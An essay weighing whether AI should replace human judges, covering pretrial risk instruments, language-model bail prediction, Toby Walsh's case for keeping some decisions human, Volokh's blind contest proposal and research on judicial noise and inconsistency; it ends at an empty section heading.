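# Whether AI should replace human judgement in judicial decisions

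## What judges decide and what machines can do in court

Courts have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to help judges. Software scores how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date, searches for precedents and summarises long files. The debate is about how far this should go, and its central question is whether a machine should decide if it decides better than a judge. In *Thinking Machines and Smiley Faces*, a speech to a conference of Australian judges, Estcourt and Marr (2019) asked whether machines would improve judicial decisions and, if so, whether courts should hand those decisions over. Stephen Estcourt was a judge of the Supreme Court of Tasmania and Karen Marr was a manager there. They drew on the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who holds that people should keep some decisions even where machines decide better.

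### The tasks within judging

Judges do several different jobs, and a machine may be good at one and poor at another. On a bail application, the judge mostly forecasts whether the person will turn up for trial and whether the police will arrest them again before then. Parole boards make forecasts too. These forecasts can be checked against what happens later, at least for the people who are released.

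To find the facts, a judge works out what happened from witnesses and documents that often conflict. Later events seldom show whether the judge believed the right witness. In other cases the parties agree on the facts and the rule is clear and settled, so the judge only has to apply it.

In sentencing, judges must also weigh purposes such as deterrence and retribution, and no measurement determines how much of one to give up for the other. Estcourt and Marr cite the legal scholars Nigel Stobbs, Dan Hunter and Mirko Bagaric, who said that more than 200 considerations influence a sentence. The three still thought sentencing was suited to automation, because courts establish most of the relevant facts before or after a fairly short plea hearing. They recommended testing sentencing algorithms alongside existing practice.

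Judges also develop the law, which can mean choosing between conflicting rules. An experiment in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses an example from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In 2004 the tribunal's appeals judges held that a person who helps an army is guilty of aiding its crimes only if the help was specifically directed at those crimes. In 2014 they held that the prosecution did not have to show this. The Australian judge Geoffrey Nettle, whom Estcourt and Marr quote, expected the public to resist leaving such choices to a computer whose makers were "unelected, unanswerable and essentially unknown".

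Most cases mix these jobs, and researchers know far more about some of them than others. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concentrates on forecasting because a missed court date or a new arrest gives a fairly clear benchmark. The legal correctness of an opinion or the right size of a damages award is much harder to measure. A good record in forecasting is therefore weak evidence that AI can do the rest of a judge's work.

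### Two kinds of machine

Risk-assessment instruments are statistical tools that turn a few recorded facts into a score. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use before trial, has nine factors covering the person's age, the current charge, any other pending charge, earlier convictions, earlier missed court dates and any earlier sentence of incarceration. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the tool does not use race, ethnicity, geography or any other information.

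Suppose the police arrest a man of 21 for a burglary without violence while another charge against him is pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction, has never served a sentence and missed one court date last year. The points tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him these results:

| Recorded fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
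|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Reported result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No violence flag |

If he were 23, he would have 5 points instead of 7 on the new-arrest scale, and a score of 4 instead of 5. A steady job or his mother's promise to drive him to court would not change his scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand or combine the three results into one. The judge receives the results with the release conditions matrix, a locally written table that helps match scores to conditions of release, but can depart from it. California Courts' public leaflet *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* says that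 a judge will always make the final decision.

COMPAS, a commercial instrument best known for a dispute over its fairness to black defendants, considers a wider range of factors than the PSA. The R Street Institute (2023) lists criminal history, substance use, family, employment or education, and living situation among COMPAS's categories. Its maker does not disclose the details, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it that suggest a weighted sum much like the PSA's. Both tools are "AI" only in a loose sense. Most instruments in use rely on classical statistics, and the only working system with more advanced machine learning that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board.

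Language models, by contrast, are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can read case papers and write a reasoned ruling. Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *IBPS*, built one for Indian bail cases. They collected 150,430 bail judgments from five High Courts and used a language model to extract from each the incident, the charges, both sides' arguments, the accused's record and health, the outcome and the judge's reasons. They then trained a model to produce the outcome and an explanation from the facts of the case. Some versions also look up the relevant statutes and add their text to the input.

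If the 21-year-old applied for bail in India, the input would describe the burglary, the charges and his record. His job and his mother's promise could count here, because the case details include his lawyer's arguments. The output would be a prediction of whether the court would grant bail, followed by a written justification.

However, the PSA estimates what the defendant will do, while the Indian system estimates what a High Court judge would do, because it learned from past rulings. In those rulings, applicants with no criminal record got bail 74.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% for applicants with a record. Whether that gap reflects sensible or excessive caution, a model trained to match the rulings will tend to repeat it.

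Posner and Saran tested a third arrangement, using a general-purpose model with no special training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, the file of a simulated war crimes appeal: the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the lower court's judgment, the tribunal's statute and one precedent. The model had to affirm or reverse the conviction and write a short opinion. Of the three machines, this one had the task closest to a judge's.

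### From support to replacement

A court can give any of these machines a small role or a large one. Six steps lead from help with research to a ruling that no human being can change:

1. Research and summary. The machine finds precedents and condenses the file. The judge does the rest.
2. Recommendation. The machine supplies a score or proposes an outcome, and the judge decides whether to follow it.
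3. Draft ruling. The machine writes a decision with reasons, which the judge corrects and signs.
4. Machine decision with human review. The machine rules, and a judge checks each ruling without deciding the case afresh.
5. Machine decision with appeal. The ruling takes effect by itself, and a judge looks at the case only if a party asks.
6. Final machine decision. No judge looks at the case at all.

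Steps one to three are decision support, and steps four to six are machine-made decisions. The boundary is less firm than the numbering implies, because a judge who signs a draft without reading it has in effect let the machine decide, whatever the court's rules call it.

In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?*, Lee (2026) recounts a report in the newspaper *La Presse* that a Quebec judge had used AI to write a judgment, and that the judgment cited cases that do not exist. A careful reading would presumably have caught them. Posner and Saran write that language models have not yet served as judges themselves.

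### Three meanings of "better"

A claim that machines decide better than judges can mean that they predict more accurately, make fewer legal errors or are more consistent. A machine can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a simple notation to compare the predictions of machines and judges. The machine's forecast is f(X), a function of recorded facts X, such as age and charges. The judge's forecast is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for useful information that only the judge can see, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε for influences that carry little or no information, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's demeanour. The machine's forecast leaves out both U and ε. Data are needed to determine which forecast is more accurate, because that depends on how much U improves the judge's forecast, how much ε distorts it, and how well f and g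 use X.

A legal error is a ruling that gets the law wrong, for instance by ignoring a binding precedent. Making fewer legal errors is a good test of better judging where the law is settled, but a weaker one where lawyers disagree about what a judge should be doing. In one experiment, 31 American federal judges tended to favour a sympathetic defendant although sympathy had no legal relevance. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, the model disregarded sympathy. A formalist, who wants cases decided by the legal rules alone, would say the model did better, but a legal realist, who accepts that fairness and circumstance also move judges, might disagree.

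Consistency means that similar cases end the same way whichever judge hears them. Its opposite is noise, the unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases. A points table avoids this noise because the same entries always yield the same score. But an instrument can be perfectly consistent and still useless, as it would be if it gave every defendant a 6.

### Errors and thresholds

Even a good forecasting tool wrongly classes some people as likely to offend (false positives) and others as unlikely to (false negatives). The number of each depends on the threshold, the score above which the court treats someone as high risk.

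Imagine 1,000 people under arrest, of whom 200 would be arrested again if the court released them all. An instrument scores their risk from 1 to 6. Of the 150 people who score 5 or 6, 70 would be arrested again, compared with 90 of the 350 who score 3 or 4 and 40 of the 500 who score 1 or 2. The court must choose whom to detain.

| | Detain scores of 5 and 6 | Detain scores of 3 and above |
|---|---|---|
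| People in detention | 150 | 500 |
| Correctly classed as high risk | 70 | 160 |
| False positives | 80 | 340 |
| False negatives | 130 | 40 |

The lower threshold prevents new arrests among 90 more people but detains 260 more who would not have been arrested again, nearly three times as many. Statistics cannot determine whether that trade-off is fair, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative. Estcourt and Marr report the view of Matthias Spielkamp, director of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that legislators, courts and an informed public should choose the threshold. A more accurate instrument would make fewer errors, but somebody would still have to decide which kind of error to prefer.

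The example also shows why an accuracy figure can mislead. The higher threshold classifies 79% of the 1,000 people correctly and the lower one 62%, but releasing everybody would be right for 80%. Researchers therefore often use the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who would be arrested again has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who would not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5, a perfect instrument 1, and the imaginary instrument 0.72. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six real pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found values between 0.64 and 0.73, so the trade-off in the table is about as favourable as real courts can expect from such tools.

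The table makes one unrealistic assumption, which is that someone knows what the detained people would have done. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that a bail decision reveals only one of the two possible outcomes. A court that detains a man never learns whether he would have come back for trial. This is called the problem of selective labels, and it complicates every comparison between judges and machines.

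### How far judges use AI in 2026

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 from 1,738 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any of the tools listed. Respondents preferred products made for lawyers, such as the AI research functions in the legal database Westlaw, to general ones such as ChatGPT.

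Of the 110 judges who answered the question about how they used AI, 30.0% used it for legal research, the most common use, followed by 15.5% who used it to review documents. Only two judges (1.8%) used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. Five (4.5%) ticked "inform decisions" and two (1.8%) ticked "make decisions", but the questionnaire did not define what making a decision with AI meant.

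These numbers are rough. Nearly four in five judges did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI or unusually worried by it. Only six appeal judges answered. Fifteen judges reported using some of the tools, then said a few questions later that they did not use AI in their work. Judges may also not know how their clerks use AI. One described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on a question she had already researched and got one in which ten of the eleven cited cases were fake.

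The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales stated in its October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI will "support but not replace" judicial decisions. Its pilots have covered tasks including summaries, transcription, redaction and chronologies, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026). Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, goes a little further and uploads each finished judgment to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check it for inconsistencies, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026).

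The government has larger plans for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. The court had a backlog of about 80,200 cases at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). In June 2026 the justice minister, David Lammy, announced AI assistants to help with research and case analysis, and a tool to help judges find cases that are ready for trial. The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, who heads the judiciary, told a parliamentary committee that week that the idea was "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", the Law Gazette reported. Nobody had yet built the assistants when Lammy announced them, according to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026). The ministry intends to test them in controlled settings before any are used in court.

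## Walsh's argument that some decisions should stay human

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, gives a reason for keeping human judges that is meant to hold even as machines improve, unlike the objection that today's machines are not good enough. He makes the argument in three books, but the machine he imagines and how firmly he states his conclusion change from one book to the next.

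### Three books

*It's Alive!* (2017) is about decisions in general. In Estcourt and Marr's paraphrase, its ultimate message is that AI can lead to good or bad outcomes, and that people should hand over to machines only some of the decisions they could, even where machines decide better than people.

In *2062* (2018), Walsh argues that few choices are harder for a society than whether to take away someone's liberty. He thinks we would give up something important in our humanity if we left such choices to robots, even if programs learned to avoid bias. His objection therefore goes beyond the best-known complaint about courtroom algorithms at the time, which was that COMPAS was racially biased. But an unbiased program could still make more mistakes than a judge, so this passage alone does not commit Walsh to keeping decisions human when a machine would make better ones.

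He does not want to ban the algorithms either. Estcourt and Marr report his view that any algorithm will have biases, however its makers set it, because it predicts from general statistics rather than one person's situation. (A points table, for example, may ignore a mother's promise to drive her son to court.) Even so, he thinks people can use algorithms to reach wiser and fairer decisions than they usually make on their own, as long as they think carefully about what fairness should mean in each setting. He is cheerful about automation in general. In *Humanity confronts a defining question* (2018), a university press release for the book, he hopes for a future where "we let the machines take the sweat" and people have time for their families and art.

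In *Machines Behaving Badly* (2022), Walsh writes that we might prefer human empathy and accountability to machines that are slightly less fallible, and that perhaps judges should always decide whether someone goes to jail. Because he says only "slightly", somebody could agree with him and still want a machine that made a tenth of a judge's mistakes. "Might" and "perhaps" also leave room for a different answer about jail. Walsh is much more definite about autonomous weapons. Times Higher Education's *Rise of the killer robot* reports his view that machines must not decide who is killed, because they "do not have the ethics to do so".

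Another of Walsh's examples is the algorithm used to adjust A-level grades, which universities use to admit students. In 2020 the pandemic stopped British pupils from sitting their exams, so teachers proposed grades and Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used the algorithm to adjust them. The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results, so a strong pupil at a school with a weak record could lose a grade because of how earlier pupils had done. It lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades. After protests, the government dropped it within days and gave pupils the grades their teachers had proposed, which were far higher than the results of earlier years.

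The pupils' reaction is weaker evidence for Walsh's view than it seems. They were angry about grades they thought were wrong, which is a complaint about outcomes, and anyone who got a higher grade from the teachers had an obvious reason to prefer them. A proper test would be whether pupils still wanted teachers to grade them when they knew an algorithm was more accurate.

### The question reaches the judges

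Estcourt and Marr could draw on the two earlier books when they addressed the judges' conference in Hobart in January 2019. They spent most of the speech on the conditions for trusting a machine, such as audits for bias, transparency, legislation and a sceptical public. These conditions would help ensure that a machine could decide some legal outcomes as fairly as a judge. But they said this might only produce "another competent judge".

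Returning to Walsh, Estcourt and Marr wrote that human judges can explain their decisions, while deep learning systems (the kind of AI behind today's language models) so far could not, and that a machine has no consciousness with which to consider its reasons ethically. The point about explanation is weaker now, because GPT-4o wrote an opinion for each ruling in Posner and Saran's experiment, although the reasons a system writes down may not be its real ones. Estcourt and Marr added that even if machines could explain their decisions and reflect on them ethically, people would still have to ask whether they should hand over every decision that machines make better, or only some.

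The firmest answer in Estcourt and Marr's speech came from Christopher Markou, then a doctoral student in law at Cambridge, who thought handing judicial decisions to machines was a terrible idea. Markou asked why we bother choosing juries of our peers if an algorithm could do the work. In his view, the law has never demanded perfection, only the best that human abilities allow, and people learn over time not to repeat their mistakes. Estcourt and Marr allowed that one "might be tempted to agree". They mentioned software that reads witnesses' faces for signs of lying, and called Walsh's question a riddle. They said that they "do not purport to have the answer" and closed with some court cases about emoji.

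Two years later, Estcourt (2021) put the same question to law students in *Beware the March of AI*. This time he ended with the passage about liberty and humanity from *2062*, which may hint at his sympathies, but he added only that the profession had to address the issue now. A more senior Australian judge has since expressed the same worry. According to Neilson (2026), in *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*, Chief Justice Peter Quinlan had an AI system rewrite a favourite poem as song lyrics and concluded that it lacked conscious experience. Quinlan fears that this lack could make law "inhuman".

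### Walsh's remarks in 2025 and 2026

Walsh has lately spent more time on other dangers. UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026) reports a February speech in which he called for AI laws and attacked scam advertisements, AI companions and the use of copyrighted books to train models. His latest book, *God AI*, is about the risk of human extinction, according to a review in The Point (2026). Some of his recent remarks still bear on his older argument that some decisions should stay human.

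*Panel Session 5* (Durrant-Whyte, Lu and colleagues, 2026) transcribes a 2025 forum in Sydney where the chair complained that nobody can guarantee what a language model will do. Walsh replied that the failings of these models are mostly human failings too, and that we put people in delicate positions anyway. He thought that we trust doctors with our lives because we have built institutions around them, and that the task was to build institutions around AI "so that we can put them in those sorts of places".

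He was talking about medicine. If the same holds for courts, it removes part of his 2022 case, because accountability depends heavily on institutions. A court could publish a machine's reasons, allow appeals against its rulings and make a named official answer for its failures, but it is harder to see how an institution could supply the empathy.

At the same forum, Walsh looked forward to self-driving cars. About a thousand people a year die on Australian roads, and he expects future generations to find it mad that we ever let humans drive. He is content to decide that question by the number of deaths, but he still keeps some tasks for himself. In Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Experte Toby Walsh* (2026), an August interview, he says that he uses AI to go through research papers but would not let a chatbot write a speech, because writing is thinking. A judge could say the same about writing a judgment,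 which would be a reason to worry about machine drafts even when a judge signs them.

### The argument in steps

Walsh does not set his view out as a formal argument, but it can take this form:

1. When people say that a machine decides better than a judge, they are comparing outcomes, such as how many people each would wrongly send to jail.
2. Who makes a decision, and how, has a value of its own, apart from the outcome.
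3. For some decisions, that value is greater than the value of the better outcomes a machine would bring.
4. So people should keep some decisions even where machines make them better.

The conclusion also requires that the value be lost when a machine decides. If a machine could show real empathy and answer for its mistakes, there would be nothing to weigh against its better record. The argument requires only that *some* decisions are like this, and Walsh's "perhaps" is about whether decisions to jail someone are among them.

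Many lawyers accept that process matters in itself. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at UNSW, says in UNSW's *AI Insider* that even if AI produced perfect-looking decisions and everyone liked the idea, "you'd still have a process problem", because the practice would go against values basic to the rule of law. Most people would probably agree that process sometimes matters outside the law too. For example, an apology that a machine writes and sends is worth less than one from the person who did the wrong, even if the machine's wording is better.

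Walsh's weighing of process against outcomes is much harder to defend. Claiming that process has value doesn't establish how much, and in a criminal court that value must be weighed against the consequences for people.

### A dilemma about the word "better"

Suppose a court must decide which of 1,000 defendants to send to jail. Judges would get 200 cases wrong, and a machine would get 150 wrong. For simplicity, assume each mistake sends someone to jail who should have gone free.

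If empathy and accountability are part of what makes a decision good, the machine was never better overall. It made fewer mistakes, but its decisions lacked both qualities, and a full assessment might favour the judges. Walsh's claim would then be uncontroversial, since few people would dispute that a decision should stay with whoever makes it better.

If they are not, the machine really was better, and the court has kept its judges for some other reason. Having a human make the decisions then means that 50 more people are wrongly jailed. If each of them spends six months there, that is 25 years of wrongful imprisonment in total.

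The figure of 50 is also a net figure. Suppose the judges and the machine are both wrong in the same 90 cases, the judges alone are wrong in another 110, and the machine alone is wrong in another 60. Giving the decisions to the machine would spare 110 people from jail and jail 60 whom a judge would have freed. Those 60 would have a real grievance against the machine, but there are fewer of them than people spared.

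Walsh could accept that empathy and accountability are part of a good decision. By "better" he would then mean better on what researchers can count, and he would be warning courts not to mistake that for everything that makes a decision good. Lord Sumption, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, takes a compatible view of judging, writing: "Impression as well as moral and emotional response are important" (quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in a book edited by Ryberg and Roberts, makes the related point that one must know what ideal the improvements are aimed at before calling AI sentencing an improvement.

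This is a reasonable position, but it gives up the claim that human decisions should be preferred even to better ones. It also has to be true of actual judges. A tired judge with a long list of cases may show little empathy, and a judge who feels for one defendant but not the next adds noise. The 31 federal judges who tended to favour a sympathetic defendant were showing a kind of empathy in a case where the law gave it no role.

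The other reply is to accept the 50 and argue that keeping the decision human justifies them. Legal systems already accept some drawbacks for the sake of procedure. Markou's juries are slow and expensive, and few people would abolish them on learning that a panel of experts made slightly fewer mistakes. But the comparison is limited. Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt because they would rather free several guilty people than jail an innocent one. In the example, however, Walsh's preference puts more innocent people in jail.

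Still, all 1,000 defendants get a human decision, and only 50 are wrongly jailed because of it. Let *v* be the value to each defendant of having a person decide, as a share of the harm of one wrongful jailing. If values and harms simply add up, the court should keep its judges when 1,000 × *v* is greater than the 50 extra mistakes, so *v* must be above 5%. The next table, also with invented numbers, shows how this threshold changes with the size of the gap.

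| Judges' mistakes | Machine's mistakes | Extra people wrongly jailed if judges decide | Value of a human decision needed to justify this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 10 | 1% of the harm of a wrongful jailing |
| 200 | 150 | 50 | 5% |
| 200 | 20 | 180 | 18% |

"Slightly less fallible" describes the top row well. It is easy to believe that a hearing before a person is worth a hundredth of the harm of a wrongful jailing, but much harder to believe it is worth nearly a fifth. An argument that works against today's AI may therefore fail against a more accurate one, unless human decisions are so valuable that no number of mistakes could outweigh their value. Walsh's hedges suggest that he would not make that claim.

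Many people would object to adding up benefits and harms this way, because they think a small benefit to a thousand people cannot make up for months of wrongful jail for fifty. If they are right, even the top row is hard to defend. Others would say that the main value belongs to society rather than to the defendants. Walsh seems to use "our humanity" to mean something that a whole society keeps or loses, which nobody has a unit to measure.

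Walsh supports letting machines advise judges, which could reduce the number of extra mistakes that come from keeping human judges. If judges who saw the machine's advice made 160 mistakes instead of 200, keeping them would lead to 10 extra wrongful jailings instead of 50. Experiments would need to test whether advice helps judges this much. These figures are invented, and selective labels make real error rates hard to establish.

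### Which decisions, at what cost and who chooses

Walsh singles out decisions that take away someone's liberty, but he gives no general test for which decisions should stay human. The stakes alone cannot be the test, because driving is a matter of life and death and he would gladly leave it to machines. A more promising difference is that a driver who kills someone usually does so by accident, while a judge jails someone deliberately and in the community's name. If what matters is that a person should answer for deliberate harm, or that only people can condemn on behalf of others, then sentencing belongs with judges more clearly than bail does, because at a bail hearing the defendant has not yet been found guilty and much of the work is forecasting.

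Yet a bail decision can also put a person in jail. In *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, Jha reports that DY Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, says AI must not decide bail or other matters of liberty from probability scores. A civil ruling that takes away someone's home or children may hurt more than a week in jail, and Walsh's remarks about jail do not settle whether a human should make it.

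Walsh uses only the word "slightly" to describe what would be lost by keeping these decisions human. A court or parliament that wanted to follow him would have to say how many extra mistakes it would accept, and reconsider that limit whenever a better machine appeared.

Walsh thinks society should choose which decisions stay human, and his call for AI laws suggests a role for parliaments. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, resists machine-made decisions unless the parties have given fully informed consent. The two positions could easily conflict. Most voters will never face jail, so they would enjoy the comfort of knowing that people judge people while defendants bore the extra mistakes. In the example, a defendant has a 20% risk of wrongful jail before a judge and a 15% risk before the machine. Some defendants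 would surely pick the machine, and Walsh would have to explain why our humanity requires them to take the higher risk.

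## The case for letting machines decide where they do better

A defendant who would rather take the machine's 15% risk of wrongful jail than a judge's 20% can argue that courts exist to reach good rulings, so whoever reaches more of them should decide. Thomsen (2020) makes this case for sentencing in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, arguing that a properly designed program would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do. Thomsen adds that courts have a moral reason to use the method that comes closest, so they ought to use the program, all else being equal.

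Walsh would deny that all else is equal. A sceptic might do better to attack the first step, because "properly designed" is a large assumption and someone would have to show that a real program meets that description.

### Volokh's contest

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argues in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that we should assess judges by their rulings, regardless of whether a brain or a program produces them. He proposes a blind contest in which a program and ten average judges each write opinions in, say, ten test cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, then evaluates the opinions without knowing which came from the program. If the program does at least as well as the average judge, it is good enough to replace one. It need not match the best judges, because most litigants don't get them. A program for a supreme court would have to match the experienced appeal judges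 who are the usual candidates.

Volokh has the panel judge opinions by persuasiveness rather than correctness because lawyers disagree about what is correct, and one lawyer may think several answers defensible. This test also suggests how to build the program. The software writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, then rules for the result whose opinion it estimates to be most persuasive. If it estimates that its best opinion for reversing a conviction would persuade 70% of retired judges and its best opinion for upholding the conviction would persuade 40%, it reverses.

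Testing how well contestants find facts needs a different contest, since a persuasive account of events can be false. Volokh would show the contestants recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, for instance because decisive evidence turned up later, and count how often each contestant gets it right. He admits that these cases are not typical, because in many real disputes nobody ever learns the truth.

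A successful program would begin by drafting opinions for a judge to check. Once judges almost never had to change the drafts, Volokh would let it decide by itself, much as a law firm stops checking a junior lawyer's every brief after making him a partner. He wants to go beyond drafts because the judge who checks them may reintroduce prejudices that the program lacks, such as favouring good-looking litigants or lawyers who donated to the judge's election campaign. He thinks the change would need constitutional authorisation in the United States.

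Volokh replies to people who want compassion from a judge that the panel can look for that too. If the program wins a contest for the wisest and most compassionate rulings, defendants will get more compassionate rulings from it, even if it feels nothing for them. Volokh finds that sufficient, though Walsh presumably would not.

A program that writes much better than the average judge could win the contest with worse rulings, and this weakness has become more serious since 2019 because language models now write fluently. Volokh expects retired judges to resist being swayed by good writing, after decades of listening to advocates. He adds that if the program does persuade them, they believe its rulings are right and can hardly call it a bad judge. But they may be mistaken, and the better the program argues, the weaker its victory is as evidence of good judgement. One remedy would be to have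 the program write up the human judges' rulings too, so that every ruling is argued equally well.

An average can also hide rare disasters. A single program might decide all the cases in a country, so a flaw or a successful hack could affect far more people than one corrupt judge. Volokh suggests reducing this risk by having several separately written programs vote, at least on questions of fact.

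### The judges we have

Volokh uses average judges as the benchmark, and the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao makes a similar argument. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, Chiao would compare computers with the existing system rather than an ideal that no court has reached.

Some common complaints about machines look weaker when machines are compared with judges. One is that risk-assessment instruments will repeat past discrimination because they count earlier arrests. American surveys find that black and white people use illegal drugs at similar rates, but black users are more likely to end up in the criminal justice system. However, judges deciding on bail also look at arrest records, and they would still make predictions without the instrument.

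Chiao would therefore measure how many mistakes each method makes and how much racial imbalance it adds to what the police and prosecutors pass on. If one method does better on both measures, the choice is easy, and simulations with New York bail records suggest that an algorithm could do so. If each method does better on one, the public has to decide which matters more.

He applies the same reasoning to individual attention. A judge can in principle notice anything about a person, but many bail hearings are short and rest on little information, so a machine should be compared with what judges notice on an ordinary day.

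Comparing machines with judges still requires a measure of performance, and Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial intelligence at sentencing*, argues that nobody has an adequate one yet. A measure for risk scores would have to weigh false positives against false negatives. But how bad it is to keep someone in prison too long depends partly on how severe a sentence they deserved, and theories of punishment are vague about that. A program that decides whole sentences could be judged by whether it gives the sentence a judge would have given, but judges often disagree, so there may be no single sentence to match.

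Ryberg's doubts apply to any claim that machines sentence better overall. It is easier to show that judges have a particular fault that a machine could avoid, and researchers have gathered a lot of evidence of one such fault, inconsistency.

### How much judges vary

Swinburne University of Technology's *Setting a precedent in the use of artificial intelligence* (2019) mentions a study of 71,000 offences which suggested that one court in the Australian state of Victoria was three times more likely than others to imprison people for the same offence. The difference could simply reflect the cases each court heard, since thefts in one town may be more serious than thefts in another. Courts that assign cases more or less at random provide better evidence, because over many cases each judge should get a similar mix.

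Many American immigration courts assign cases to judges at random. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared judges who worked in the same building and heard applicants from the same country. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Luck and differences between the applicants might explain part of that 83-point gap, but they are very unlikely to explain all of it.

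Individual judges are inconsistent too. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse asylum if they had granted it in the previous case, although a strong claim in one case is no reason to expect a weak one in the next. Judges probably expect good and bad claims to alternate more than they do, as a gambler expects red after a run of black. The effect is far smaller than the gap in Miami, but no theory of asylum law could justify it.

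Irrelevant numbers can also influence a sentence. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave German legal professionals a shoplifter's case file and had them roll dice to determine the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either 3 or 9. Participants who rolled a 3 proposed about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 proposed about eight. People may take more care in a real court, where someone's liberty is at stake, but a real prosecutor's demand also looks much more authoritative than a pair of dice.

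The most famous study in this field, *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), is also one of the most doubtful. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on parole boards. Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end. The rate returned to about 65% after the judges' meal break. Many readers concluded that judges are more likely to keep people in prison when they are hungry.

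Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in the same year that the order of the cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who rarely win, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they accounted for whether a prisoner had a lawyer.

Andreas Glöckner showed with simulations in 2016 that sensible timekeeping could produce much of the drop. Rulings in a prisoner's favour take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before lunch will mostly hear short, unsuccessful ones then. Hunger may still have some effect, but the fall from 65% to almost nothing is poor evidence of how large that effect is.

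### The argument from noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein turned findings like these into a general argument for rules and algorithms in *Noise* (2021). One of their main examples is a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 imaginary cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by nearly four years on average on the same case. Some judges were harsher than others overall, and judges also disagreed about which cases deserved the harshest sentences. The same judge may also decide differently on another day.

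The argument rests on a formula from statistics:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is how far the average decision is from the right one, and noise is how widely decisions scatter around their own average, measured by their standard deviation. In a hypothetical court, the right sentence for a certain kind of burglary is 24 months. Two judges each hear half the cases, and the court is considering two programs.

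| Who decides | Sentence in months | Bias | Noise | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two judges | 18 or 30 | 0 | 6 | 36 |
| Program A | Always 28 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Program B | Always 32 | 8 | 0 | 64 |

Program A's sentences are always too harsh, but they are closer to the right sentence than either judge's. Program B is just as consistent but does worse than both judges. Consistency therefore improves sentencing only if the program's bias is small enough.

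Bias is hard to measure in a real court because nobody knows what the right sentence is. Noise is easier to measure, because if two judges give different sentences in the same case, at least one of them must be wrong, whatever the right sentence is. This is the best answer to Ryberg's complaint about missing measures, but it covers only noise, which is half of the formula.

In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, Ryberg also draws on retributivism, the view that punishment should be in proportion to the crime, to question the case for reducing disparity. Suppose the deserved sentence is 24 months, and one judge gives 24 while another gives 30. A program that gave everybody 27 would end the disparity, but nobody would get the deserved sentence. Under the formula this is an improvement, because the average squared error falls from 18 to 9. But a retributivist need not agree that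 one error of six months is worse than two errors of three months.

### A trial in sentencing

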